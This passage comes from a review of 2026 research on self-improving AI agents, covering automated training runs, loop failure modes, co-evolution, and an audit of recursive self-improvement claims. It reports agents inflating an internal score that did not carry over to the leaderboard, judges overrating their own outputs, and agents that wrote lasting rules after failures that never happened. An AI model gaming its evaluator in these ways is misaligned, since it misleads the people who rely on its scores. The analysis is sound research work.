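| Written by the model without this testing | 42.9% |

Before the method had also improved its own procedure for revising skills, the revised skills scored 55.9%, about the same as the human-written ones. The human-written skills still scored clearly higher in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people because they wrote their skills independently of the benchmark and didn't tune them on test results.

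Still, this is some of the best evidence for the hierarchy, because access to tests turned a small loss into a large gain while the model and benchmark stayed the same. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the tests, since the method also used millions of tokens on each skill.

### An automated training run

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) is the survey's closest example of an AI system developing another AI system without human review. Its agents improved a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters for a public reasoning contest run by the chipmaker Nvidia. They worked on post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data.

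In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same setup, which people had checked beforehand. One reran the original recipe to measure chance variation, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. Another agent then used the results to write the search policy for the next round. On 1 June 2026, the resulting model ranked eighth out of about 4,000 on the public leaderboard, with a score of 0.86 compared with 0.87 for the best human entry.

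| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting setup | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round three, the agents learned to raise the internal score, especially on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score barely changed. Under the next policy, they treated internal gains as suspect and looked for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score. Chen and colleagues describe this as a system correcting its own corrupted improvement signal, and later as a first sign that such loops might escape their evaluators' mistakes.

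That gives the system slightly too much credit. Its fixed rules, which the agents couldn't edit, already ranked the leaderboard above the internal score and treated a gap between them as a signal. The agents did impressive work in noticing the gap and devising a response, but people had already chosen which score to trust. The run is therefore an example of bounded refinement with very little human involvement.

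The leaderboard also guided the search, so 0.86 isn't a score on a completely fresh test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the result comes from a single, unreplicated run. Only the search policy and a log of discoveries carried over between rounds, so the newly trained model didn't become one of the agents doing the research.

### Four ways a loop can fail

Chen and colleagues identify four failure modes. The first is the self-confirming loop, in which the evaluator shares the biases of the model that produces the answer. They cite Chuyi Tan and colleagues, who show that rewards tied to a model's confidence are too high for the mistakes it is most confident about. Image models can fail in a similar way, learning to give consistent answers while making too little use of the image.

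The second is model collapse, already a concern in the 2024 survey. Chen and colleagues cite a paper by Hector Zenil for the claim that models degrade if the share of outside information falls towards zero. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim say in a revised version, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), that requiring the share to stay above some fixed level is too strong.

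Their simplified model shows why. In each round *s*, outside data has a weight $\alpha_s$ (alpha), and the share of the original error that remains after *t* rounds is

$$\beta_t = \prod_{s<t}(1-\alpha_s)$$

If the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink towards zero, but only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds. If they shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the error remains however long the process continues. The error that remains depends on how much correction accumulates over all the rounds. The formula tracks only the original error, but real training can add new errors in every round. Chen and colleagues say nobody has established how much outside information a practical system needs.

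In diversity collapse, the range of tasks narrows. A model that sets problems for another can settle on a few kinds that earn it a reward, leaving the solver little new to learn. Conversations between models can also drift into similar patterns, whatever topic they started with.

In the fourth failure, which Chen and colleagues call frame lock-in, the agent keeps pursuing an objective that no longer matters. Suppose the billing company's customers all switch to an electronic format with unambiguous dates. The agent could keep getting better at reading ambiguous dates, with accurate tests and a rising score, even though no one needs it to anymore.

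Chen and colleagues argue that a loop can detect the first three failures from quantities it already tracks, but not the fourth. This claim is doubtful for the self-confirming loop. If a model is confident and consistent about a wrong date, every quantity the loop tracks may look normal until someone checks the model's answers against an outside source.

Their evidence for frame lock-in is also thin, which they partly acknowledge by calling it scattered. In one example, agents in a physics simulation reached the right answer but defended an explanation that their own data contradicted, which is a different problem from having an outdated objective. In a more relevant study, agents received records of earlier failed attempts at open-ended tasks. The records sped up progress but could also keep a capable agent from trying a different approach.

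### What the two axes cannot record

Chen and colleagues list two things their axes leave out. One is whether the objective is still the right one, since the grid records what improves and who checks it against the current criteria. The verification hierarchy has the same limit. It can help with judging a proposed research direction, but it doesn't cover coming up with directions or noticing that an old question is no longer worth answering. The SoundnessBench benchmark already tests how well models judge research proposals. It uses 1,099 proposals, and twelve leading models were too optimistic about their soundness.

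The grid also omits a system's history. A system that improves its answers, then its evaluator and then its research methods appears in three categories, but the grid doesn't show whether lessons from one stage helped with the next. Chen and colleagues cite a study of "scientific amnesia", in which repeated training preserved a model's learned behaviour but added no knowledge of how to run the next round of training better.

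Chen and colleagues decided against a third axis for these properties because they knew of no measurements for it in the 1,250 papers. Instead, they suggested measuring how much evidence a system needs before it drops an outdated objective, and whether it ever abandons work that is still raising its score and is later proved right. A benchmark could give systems deliberately outdated objectives and score them on whether they notice. In July 2026, they wrote that such a benchmark could be built but didn't exist.

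The grid also leaves out the verification hierarchy, which the survey doesn't acknowledge. A billing agent that checks its rules with a proof checker and a billing agent that relies on its own confidence fall into the same category if neither has human review. Since the survey's main argument is that the evaluator limits improvement, the kind of evaluator would have been a natural third axis, and most papers already describe the evaluator they use.

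## Environments, groups of agents and coding in other surveys of 2026

Chen and colleagues' four targets do not include an agent's environment, such as the tasks it receives, the websites it visits or the other agents it deals with. Several other surveys of 2026 add the environment to the things that can evolve. Another covers only agents that write software.

### The environment as a partner

Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, argue that agents can't get far beyond human expertise while they depend on human-labelled examples and human-designed rewards. They expect further progress to come mainly from the environment, which they describe as an "optimizable partner" that becomes more complex along with the agent. Their survey, released in February, has three branches:

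| Branch | What happens | Subdivisions |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centred | The agent gets more out of its own model | More computation while answering; training on material it generated |
| Environment-centred | The agent gathers knowledge and experience from outside | Stored knowledge; past experience; the agent's modules; the arrangement of several agents |
| Joint | Agent and environment change together | Several agents learning together; training the environment |

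The branches overlap more than a reader would expect from their names. Xiang and colleagues define an agent as including its memory and tools, but treat refining those tools as environment-centred. Their model-centred branch includes Absolute Zero, which gets its feedback by running code, and SOAR, a program-writing method for which they list the environment as the feedback source. In practice, the distinction between the two branches is close to the older one between a model and its scaffold. The billing agent's note about French dates and its date-format program would both be environment-centred, even though the agent keeps them.

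Xiang and colleagues consider the joint branch the most important for future research, but its boundaries are unclear. They list R-Zero, with its Challenger and Solver, in the model-centred branch, although their table gives co-evolution as its core mechanism.

Their definition of an environment is also a problem because it requires objective, deterministic feedback, such as the result of a unit test. That suits coding and mathematics, but an environment that developers have trained may return wrong feedback. For example, the web pages that WebEvolver predicts can be wrong.

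### Agents that evolve with other agents or their tasks

Co-evolution means that two or more parts adapt, and each changes the conditions under which the other adapts. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, made it the subject of a whole survey in August. They describe one step of change as

$$S^{t+1} = \Omega(S^t, \tau^t)$$

*S* is the whole system (the agents and their environment), and τ is the record of what happened. The evolution mechanism Ω takes both and produces the next version of the system.

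Co-evolution requires at least two parts of *S* to change and put pressure on each other. An agent counts as one part even if its weights and scaffold both change, so it doesn't qualify. Neither does an agent that practises against old copies of itself if only the newest copy learns.

In the survey's first stage, agents evolve with other agents while the environment stays fixed. They may compete, as in SPAG, a word game in which one model tries to make a second say a secret word while the second tries to guess it. They may also cooperate, as in WaltzRL, which trains a critic that earns a reward only if its advice improves its partner's next response. Some methods also change the agents' roles and who communicates with whom.

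The second stage adds changes to the tasks, the feedback or the world the agents act in. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly proposes that environments should adjust their tasks and rules to an agent's current ability.

Suppose a generator writes practice invoices and a solver reads the dates on them. After every 100 invoices, Ω trains the solver on its correct answers. If the solver got more than 70 right, Ω also has the generator add another ambiguous date to each invoice. The numbers here are invented:

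| Round | Ambiguous dates per invoice | Invoices read correctly | Change to the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80 | Adds a date |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | None |
| 3 | 2 | 75 | Adds a date |
| 4 | 3 | 45 | None |

The solver's progress makes the invoices harder, which gives it something new to learn. Its score falls from 80 to 45 even though it is improving, because the test keeps changing. Only rounds two and three, which are equally difficult, show the improvement directly. Zong and colleagues therefore recommend adding fixed benchmarks, matches against older partners, and evaluators that took no part in the training.

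This definition of co-evolution is broad. The generator in the example does little more than count, but it qualifies because it changes and puts pressure on the solver. Zong and colleagues also include methods that only adjust how often an agent sees each task in an existing pool.

They assign a model that sets tasks to the environment, on the grounds that it isn't a peer working on the same task. Yet they treat an attacker that writes harmful prompts for a defender to refuse as an agent, although those prompts are the defender's tasks. They also split methods that train an evaluator between stages, placing RL Tango, which trains a verifier together with the model it checks, in the first and CURE, which trains a model to write both code and its tests, in the second.

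The survey by Xiang and colleagues seems to cover co-evolution between agents, although Zong and colleagues say it doesn't. Its joint branch has a subdivision for agents whose policies evolve together.

### Changing the evolution mechanism

In the invoice example, the rule for making tasks harder never changes. In the third stage, which Zong and colleagues call meta co-evolution, the system can revise that rule:

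$$\Omega^{t+1} = \Gamma^t(S^t, \Omega^t, \tau^t), \qquad S^{t+1} = \Omega^{t+1}(S^t, \tau^t)$$

Γ (capital gamma) is a revision process that the system generates for itself. It takes the current system, the current mechanism and the record of what happened, and produces a new mechanism, which produces the next system. For example, if the solver stopped improving at five ambiguous dates per invoice, Γ might replace "add a date" with "write invoices like the ones the solver got wrong". The same change wouldn't count as Γ if an engineer made it by hand. The formula doesn't require the new mechanism to be better than the old one. Whether it is better is a separate question, which experiments in October and November 2026 addressed.

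Very little existing work reaches this stage. Promptbreeder, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can all modify the way they change themselves, but Zong and colleagues call them precursors because each is a single evolving entity. Their one example of a system that goes further is the Red Queen Gödel Machine, where the joint results of agents and evaluators guide later changes. The stages don't necessarily occur in order, since an agent can rewrite its own improver without having co-evolved with anything.

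Zong and colleagues see meta co-evolution as a route towards open-endedness, in which a system keeps producing meaningful new results instead of settling at a fixed endpoint. They give open-endedness two conditions, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the system's capacity to adapt:

$$\Omega^{t+1} \neq \Omega^t, \qquad \lim_{t\to\infty} \mathcal{H}(S^t, \Omega^t) = \infty$$

The mechanism must keep changing, and the capacity to adapt must grow without limit. A mechanism that alternated between two rules forever would meet the first condition without producing anything new. Nobody has observed the unbounded growth that the second condition requires, no finite experiment could confirm it, and the survey gives no way to measure $\mathcal{H}$. A system can reach the third stage without such growth, because that stage requires only that a co-evolving system revise its own mechanism. An appendix describes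 open-endedness as a possible long-term outcome that co-evolution doesn't guarantee.

The evidence so far suggests that gains from co-evolution level off. Zong and colleagues compared otherwise similar systems that either let a partner or environment evolve or kept it fixed. Evolution helped in most settings in the first two stages, but the gains shrank as runs continued. They suggest that changing the mechanism might get past this plateau, but this is speculative. The plateau is also uncertain, because researchers may stop a run when it stops improving. The curves leave out runs that never improved, so they don't show how often co-evolution fails.

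### Agents that write software

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, apply questions similar to those in the what, when and how scheme of Gao and colleagues to a single field. The revised version of their survey covers 108 methods. It divides what can evolve into three groups:

- Assets are things the agent consults or uses, such as memory, skills, tools and the context it receives.
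- Architecture is the control code, the workflow and the arrangement of a team.
- The model is the set of weights.

This splits the scaffold into assets and control code, which is useful because the same lesson can work differently in each. For example, if a coding agent often submits its work without running the tests, it could save a reminder as an asset, but it would then have to find and follow it. A change to the control code could instead block every submission until the tests have run.

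Zhou and colleagues distinguish changes made within a task, after a task and across many tasks. They also separate the moments when an agent observes a problem, proposes a change, adopts it and reuses it, and they categorize the change by when the agent adopts it. For example, if the billing agent sees an error during a task but adopts its new rule only after a night of testing, it has evolved after the task.

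They then labelled each method with the signals it uses to make or select changes:

| Signal | Methods (of 108) | Example from the billing software |
|---|---|---|
| Execution outcomes | 99 | The date test fails |
| Trajectories | 87 | The agent edited the function before checking the customer's country |
| Diagnostic evidence | 55 | The error message shows the expected date and the actual one |
| Model judgements | 43 | Another model blames the date function |
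| Repository context | 37 | An earlier edit changed the date format |
| Quality attributes | 21 | The corrected function runs more slowly |
| Human judgements | 5 | A reviewer rejects the correction |

Most methods use several signals, with an average of about three.

Coding is easier to classify than most fields because software work leaves detailed records. A failed test can identify the condition the program broke. Version control shows what changed and when, and logs connect the change to the agent's actions. Developers can also rerun the old and new agents with the same code, software versions and tests. An agent that gives career advice might improve without leaving a comparable record of what helped. Even in coding, a test may pass on one run and fail on the next.

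Some methods are still hard to classify. Evo-Harness mostly saves written skills, so Zhou and colleagues count its changes as assets, although its name suggests changes to control code. AgentConductor arranges a team of agents to suit each task, but its lasting change is in the weights of the model that chooses the arrangement. Harness-R1 trains one model to edit another agent's scaffold, so the model and the agent change in different ways.

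The survey's benchmark results don't show which part of an agent is best to change. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of software repair tasks, MemCoder rose from 68.4% to 77.8% through its memory, and Live-SWE-agent rose from 70.6% to 75.4% by making tools. Agent-RLVR rose from 9.4% to 22.4% through retraining. It gained the most but started from a much lower score, and the experiments used different models and budgets.

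### How changes last and who selects them

*Agentic Evolution* (2026), by Microsoft's Sico Team, covers roughly 300 papers and examines whether the signal behind an agent's improvement stays reliable as the agent changes. Its taxonomy has three axes. The substrate is what carries the change, such as memory or weights. The consolidation pathway is how experience becomes a lasting change, for example through training or a written rule. Selective pressure, which may be autonomous or involve people, determines which changes persist.

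The Sico Team reports that failures in consolidation vary with the pathway rather than the substrate. If that is right, two changes made in the same way should fail in similar ways, even if one is in an agent's memory and the other in its control code. The claim rests on a pattern across the papers, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the pathway while keeping the substrate fixed.

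Zhou and colleagues cite two studies in which changes to an agent preserved a mistaken view of past experience. In the Phantom Guardrails study, failures that had never happened led to lasting rules in the scaffold in 15 of 60 runs. In the Memory Reward Inflation study, agents rated failed attempts highly and later retrieved them from memory. Correcting the ratings raised accuracy on a database benchmark from 54.0% to 56.9%.

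Two examples can't establish a general rule, and the two axes are hard to separate. According to *Agentic Evolution*, the choice of pathway depends on whether the substrate being changed comes in discrete pieces, whether a reliable check exists, and what infrastructure is available. Notes, unlike weights, come in discrete pieces, and a company that only rents access to a model may be unable to retrain it. The substrate therefore partly determines the pathway, so a failure that seems to come from one may come from the other.

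On the third axis, autonomous systems have the best reported results when they use a deterministic verifier that is independent of the system it judges. Without one, gains shrink and can turn into losses. The Sico Team concludes that reliable improvement then depends on human input, which is rare. The coding survey supports the claim that it is rare, since only 5 of its 108 methods use human judgements.

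Human judgement can also change. The Sico Team reviewed nearly 100 studies from cognitive science, education and labour economics, and found that ordinary use of AI can weaken people's ability to evaluate work independently, often without their noticing. The effect depends on the task and on how people use the system. An accountant who approves the billing agent's rules for a year might get worse at spotting a bad one. Chen and colleagues' human-role axis would not capture this decline, because it covers whether people review changes but not whether they remain good at it.

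Microsoft has an interest in this conclusion because it is building a platform for "Digital Workers" that evolve together with their human operators. The claim that people and agents should evolve together therefore deserves close scrutiny, though the finding about independent verifiers agrees with Chen and colleagues' separate survey.

### When the environment changes but the agent does not

The surveys disagree about whether a changed task or environment counts as improvement of the agent. Zong and colleagues say the whole system evolves, but they call it co-evolution only if an agent changes along with its environment. Liu and colleagues also require lasting improvement in both the agent and the environment, whether they take turns or learn in the same training cycle.

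Zhou and colleagues define more strictly what counts as a change to the agent. They point out that a software project can improve over many releases while the agent working on it stays the same. They treat self-play as a way of producing training tasks, so self-play counts as an update only once the agent learns from those tasks. But they count some training environments that a system keeps and adapts, such as EvoEnv's, among the system's assets, so a change to the environment can sometimes count as a change to the agent.

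Applied to the invoice example, their definitions give roughly these results:

| Change | Xiang and colleagues | Zong and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a note about French dates | Environment-centred | One agent evolves | Asset update |
| The generator writes harder invoices and the solver retrains on them | Joint, or model-centred like R-Zero | Co-evolution | Model update |
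| The generator writes harder invoices but the solver stays the same | No clear place | Only the environment changes | Possibly an asset update, if the system keeps the generator |

An agent that improves its own surroundings is a harder case. Suppose the billing agent redesigns the company's invoice template so that every date spells out the month. Its accuracy rises and stays high, although its weights and scaffold have not changed. The company benefits as much as it would from a better agent, but the agent would do no better than before at another company that used the old template.

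An experiment can separate the two effects. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing a changed agent with a frozen copy under the same conditions. They also describe a four-way comparison for weights and control code, which would work equally well for an agent and its environment. With invented numbers, the billing company might find:

| | Old template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without its notes | 60% | 95% |
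| Agent with its notes | 80% | 97% |

The notes add 20 percentage points with the old template but only 2 with the new one, so how much the agent improves depends on the environment in which the company tests it.

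## Testing whether the improver itself improves, October and November 2026

Improvers are hard to measure because how much one adds depends on the agent it starts from, much as the billing agent's notes added 20 percentage points with one invoice template and 2 with another. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues released a survey that lists the improver among the things a system can improve. Other papers from 2026 tried to measure whether a revised improver beats the one it replaced, and an October audit counted how many studies had run a test that could show this.

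### Five targets and four kinds of feedback

Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)})$$

*X* is the target, meaning whatever changes. Φ (capital phi) is the feedback, $\mathcal{I}$ is the improver, and *k* is the version number. When the billing agent writes its rule about French dates, *X* is its notes file, Φ is the error message, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the procedure that turns failures into rules. The target can be any of five things:

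| Target | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The answer to the current task | The agent corrects the date function |
| Model | The weights | Developers retrain the model on past attempts |
| Scaffold | Prompts, memory, tools or control code | The agent saves a rule about dates |
| Environment | The tasks or the world the agent acts in | A generator writes harder practice invoices |
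| Improver | The mechanism that makes the changes | The agent starts trying each new rule on old invoices before saving it |

The last row is the recursive case. With the improver in the place of *X*, the formula becomes

$$\mathcal{I}^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}(\mathcal{I}^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)})$$

so the old improver produces its own replacement. This target often overlaps with the scaffold, where Ren and colleagues had placed the improver's code, but a separate entry makes the recursive case easier to spot.

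Liu and colleagues include outputs as a target, but they don't count a better output as a lasting improvement to the agent, even if somebody keeps that output.

The survey's other axis, "Who Drives Improve", sorts feedback into four kinds:

- Human-steered feedback comes from people, for example when they choose the better of two answers. PEBBLE, a training method, stretches a limited number of such choices by relabelling old experience whenever its model of people's preferences changes.
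- Environment-grounded feedback comes from what happens when the agent acts, such as a test that passes or fails.
- AI-facilitated feedback comes from a language model, an agent or a smaller decision model that acts as judge.
- Evolving feedback comes from a mechanism that changes with experience, such as a judge that revises its own criteria.

This axis differs from loop closure, which records whether people review the changes. The categories on this axis overlap. Three of the labels identify the source of feedback, while "evolving" describes whether that source changes, so a model that rewrites its own judging criteria fits two labels. CodeT ranks programs by running them on tests that a language model wrote. Liu and colleagues count this as environment-grounded, but any mistake in the tests comes from the model.

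The two axes lead to seven milestones: refining outputs, training the model, evolving the scaffold, building environments, automating feedback, co-evolution of agent and environment, and recursive self-improvement. Refining outputs leaves the agent unchanged, so the next two milestones store experience in the weights and the scaffold. A better agent then needs new environments to practise in, and once this many parts are changing, people can't judge every candidate by hand, so feedback has to be automated.

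The milestones are a less tidy classification than the axes. Five of them are the five targets, automated feedback belongs to the other axis, and co-evolution combines two targets. A system also doesn't have to reach them in order. Hyperagents, for example, can rewrite its own improver while its tasks stay fixed.

### Mechanism-oriented and recursion-oriented surveys

Liu and colleagues divide earlier surveys into two groups. Mechanism-oriented surveys map the technical routes to improvement and sort methods by what changes, when it changes, the learning signal, or how a model and its environment evolve together. Recursion-oriented surveys examine how recursive improvement differs from ordinary repeated optimisation and how much of the process runs without people. By these descriptions, the surveys by Gao, Fang, Ren and Xiang and their colleagues belong to the first group, and the July 2026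 survey by Chen, Wang and Qu to the second.

Some surveys fit both. Ren and colleagues sort methods by target and signal, but one of their formulas includes an improver that can rewrite itself. Zong and colleagues' survey of co-evolution mostly covers mechanisms until its third stage, in which the evolution mechanism also changes.

The split is still helpful because the two groups' questions need different evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine's code shows which parts it changes and where it keeps the changes. Finding out whether a late version makes better changes than an early one takes an experiment that does more than track whether scores rise.

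### Why better agents don't prove a better improver

A system can keep producing better agents with an improver that never changes. Even when the improver does change, rising scores don't show that the change helped.

Suppose the billing agent reads 60% of dates correctly in January, 70% in February and 82% in March. It used its old procedure for writing rules from January to February, then rewrote the procedure and used the new one from February to March. The gain grew from 10 points to 12, but the February agent may have been easier to improve, perhaps because it already had a rule to look up the customer's country. If the gain had shrunk instead, the new procedure might still have been better, because only the hardest invoices might have been left to fix.

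Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give this problem a precise form. (They are a different team from Chen, Wang and Qu.) Let *g*(*s*, *I*) be the expected gain when improver *I* works on agent *s* with a fixed budget. A new improver is better for that agent if

$$g(s, I_{new}) > g(s, I_{old})$$

A normal run never produces both of these numbers, because it pairs the first agent with the first improver, the second agent with the second improver, and so on. If the state of the agent always determines which improver it has, the results are equally consistent with the choice of improver making no difference. Repeating the run doesn't help, because it only adds more pairs of the same kind.

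Matching the agents' scores doesn't help either. In the audit's example, agents A and B both score zero, and any improver adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. A researcher who saw the old improver work on A and the new one work on B would find a difference of 0.7 between two equally good improvers.

What does work is to make two copies of one agent, give the old improver one copy and the new improver the other, allow both the same budget, and compare the resulting agents on tasks that neither improver used. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. With invented numbers, the billing company might find:

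| Starting agent | After the old procedure | After the new procedure |
|---|---|---|
| January's (60%) | 70% | 74% |
| February's (70%) | 78% | 82% |

The monthly records contain only two of these four results, 70% and 82%, and from those the new procedure appears to be 2 points better. The full table shows that it is 4 points better from either starting agent. The records show only half of this advantage because February's agent was harder to improve.

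The test requires researchers to separate the improver from the rest of the agent and attach it to another agent. This is easy if the improver is a separate module, but harder if it is spread through the agent's prompts and memory. A new improver may also look bad because of the agent it works on. Liu and colleagues point out that producing an update is different from benefiting from it, since the underlying model may fail to follow its revised scaffold.

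Some researchers use a looser comparison, running the whole loop with an improver that can change and again with a frozen one. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for an agent that predicts whether a conference will accept a research paper. The agent started at 0, partly because its answers were in the wrong format. After 100 rounds, the median test score was 0.710 with the changeable improver and still 0 with the frozen one. This is strong evidence that letting the improver change helped in this setting, but it doesn't isolate the improver, because the two runs soon contained very different agents.

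### Results from MetaRSI-v1 and AIDE²

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result from a swap test. Its system, MetaRSI-v1, can write training data, edit its scaffold and retrain its weights. A scheduler decides which of these to do next and can revise how each one diagnoses failures and proposes changes. After each "term", a stretch of work with a fixed budget, another agent revises the scheduler's instructions. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is used for all these roles, so none of the ideas come from a stronger model.

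The first term raised the average score on four benchmarks of coding, science and mathematics by 10.9 points. Tan and colleagues then copied the resulting system and ran the second term twice, once with the original improver and once with the revised one. The original added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2, averaged over five runs. The revised improver did better on all four benchmarks, by margins of 1.6 points on command-line tasks to 3.3 on competition mathematics.

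They continued both paths to a fifth term:

| | Original improver | Revised improver |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in term 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Gain in term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total gain over five terms | 20.7 | 26.2 |

Only the second term is a clean swap test. From the third term on, the two paths start from different systems, so the difference between their totals includes the effects of earlier terms. That difference grew every term, but the two paths' gains differed by 0.7 points in term five, compared with 2.3 points in term two. Both systems had less left to gain by term five, so the smaller difference in gains doesn't show that the revised improver got worse.

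Tan and colleagues expect gains to shrink in a loop like this one. They argue that the system only rearranges abilities the model already has, so it eventually needs outside information, such as a document, a measurement or help from an expert. They also report two results that suggest why the revised improver did better. It kept 68% of its accepted policy changes into the following term, compared with 38% for the original, and it lost 8.2% of the available gain through its choices of what to do next, compared with 16.5% for the original.

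The same paper also reports a series of successively better agents, but without a swap test. Six leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each edited its own scaffold over three terms. Their average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rose from 80.0 to 91.3, with successive gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. The agents' gains are impressive, but they leave open whether any agent became better at improving itself.

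*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a less clear result for AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a machine-learning model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent, tests the new version and keeps it if it scores higher than the best so far.

In eight days, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the research agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI's production agent, which the company had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final research agent also matched or beat Weco's agent on four benchmarks that weren't used to choose the rewrites. The outer loop used Weco's human-built agent throughout, so in the terms of Liu and colleagues, the process improved the target but not the improver. Srikanth and colleagues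 nevertheless call it recursive self-improvement.

The four outside benchmarks matter more here than the seven accepted rewrites. Chen and colleagues calculate how many useless proposals a loop would accept by luck if it kept every new high score. The first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting agent, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best of three, and so on. For *N* proposals, the expected number accepted is

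$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

which comes to about 4.2 for 99 proposals. AIDE² accepted seven in its main run, and two and four in two further runs, so the counts alone are not far from what luck could produce. The calculation assumes that the errors in the scores are independent, which is rarely quite true in practice.

Srikanth and colleagues then tried a new improver in what they call an ignition test. They put the research agent from step 47 of the main run in the outer loop and compared it with Weco's agent. Both rewrote the same starting agent in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final scores were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for Weco's.

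The discovered agent came close to its final score after about 20 steps, while Weco's took about 40. That could mean the discovered agent was a more efficient improver, but the runs varied too much to tell from three of each, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. More runs would have been very expensive, because testing a single rewrite means running a research agent several times on every task.

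### Measuring improvers and descendants

Hyperagents offers a way to give an improver a score of its own. A hyperagent is a single editable program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can modify both. The measure, improvement@*k*, or imp@*k*, works as follows:

1. Freeze the meta agent, so that it can't change during the test.
2. Give it a starting task agent and let it produce up to *k* new ones, each derived from the starting agent or from one of its descendants.
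3. Choose the best new agent on one set of tasks, and test it on another.
4. Subtract the starting agent's test score from the new agent's.

If the starting agent scores 40% and the best of 50 new agents scores 55%, imp@50 is 15 percentage points. Two meta agents that start with the same task agent can be compared directly on this measure, as in a swap test.

Zhang and colleagues measured imp@50 on grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a task none of the meta agents had practised. The original meta agent had a median of 0 over five runs, while hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots made large gains. In their October audit, Chen and colleagues did not accept this as a swap test, because the evolved task agent had been transferred along with the meta agent and could have caused the gains. The 3 November 2026 version of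 *Hyperagents* mostly answers this objection with a further experiment, in which the meta agent accounted for nearly all the benefit.

The measure still has weaknesses. *k* counts only the number of agents produced, so a meta agent that uses ten times the resources on each attempt has an unfair advantage. The original meta agent's score of zero is also easy to beat. The starting task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so fixing the format might account for part of any gain.

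Every system that keeps an archive of agents must also have a way to choose which one to build on next. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents with high scores. But Chen and colleagues report that Wenyi Wang and others, working on a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that a coding agent's own score can diverge from the performance of its descendants. For example, an agent that scores 50% might never lead to anything above 52%, while one that scores 45% has a descendant that reaches 60%. Wang's system therefore uses descendants' performance to guide its search. Zhang and colleagues similarly used descendants' performance to choose which hyperagents to transfer, giving less credit for gains that took more generations.

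Good descendants don't prove that an agent is a good improver, either. In these systems an agent usually edits its own code, so its descendants may be good because that code is easy to build on, even if the agent is no better than others at editing.

### The audit of 114 studies

Chen and colleagues wanted to know how often researchers test the claims they make about recursive self-improvement. They searched an online preprint archive for papers up to 17 October 2026 with that phrase, or a close variant, in the title or abstract, and found 173. They kept the 114 that ran an improvement loop, reported the outcome and claimed some improvement, including papers whose loops had failed. These were the main results:

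| What the study did | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the final system on tasks that played no part in selecting changes | 66 | 58% |
| Claimed that the improver itself improved | 27 | 24% |
| Ran two or more complete loops and tested the outcomes | 25 | 22% |
| Compared improvers, or a related component, at a matched budget | 21 | 18% |

The 18% looks better than it is, because the 21 studies ran different experiments. Only eight of them, or 7% of all the studies, ran a swap test at a matched budget, comparing an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point. Five compared a run with a changing improver to a run with a frozen one, and the other eight made some other comparison, such as freezing the evaluator.

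Of the 27 studies that claimed a better improver, four ran that test. Results favoured the new improver in three of them, including MetaRSI-v1. They were mixed in the fourth, the Self-Taught Optimizer, where the improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Other studies, including AIDE², ran the test without claiming a better improver.

Most of the other papers that made this claim did include an experiment on the improver, and nearly all of these experiments favoured the new method. But they usually tested something other than the claim, so repeating them wouldn't fix the problem.

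The audit also explains how a test can mislead even when its tasks are new. If the final grader shares the biases of the judge that guided the loop, the test inherits them. Chen and colleagues write the expected error as

$$\lambda \times (b_{final} - b_{start})$$

where *b* is how much the judge overrates a system and λ (lambda) is how strongly the grader shares that bias. If the judge comes to overrate the system by 10 points more than at the start, and the grader shares half the bias, the test overstates the gain by 5 points. In a self-play study that Chen and colleagues cite, a model's judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors.

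Outside tests can reveal a milder version of the problem. In ECG-RSI, the error rate on the data that guided the loop fell from 39.63% to 21.33% over three rounds, but the gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank each round, from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38.

The audit's method also has weaknesses. A language model read each paper and proposed codes for 30 items. A person then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the model's answers, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174 of them.

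The model seems to have coded too many studies as testing on tasks that played no part in selection. The share was 41% in the sample and 64% outside it, where nobody checked most of the codes individually. The overall figure of 58% is therefore probably too high, but the sample is too small to give an exact correction. The figures on improver comparisons are more reliable because a second coder independently checked every study that claimed a better improver or seemed to contain such a comparison.

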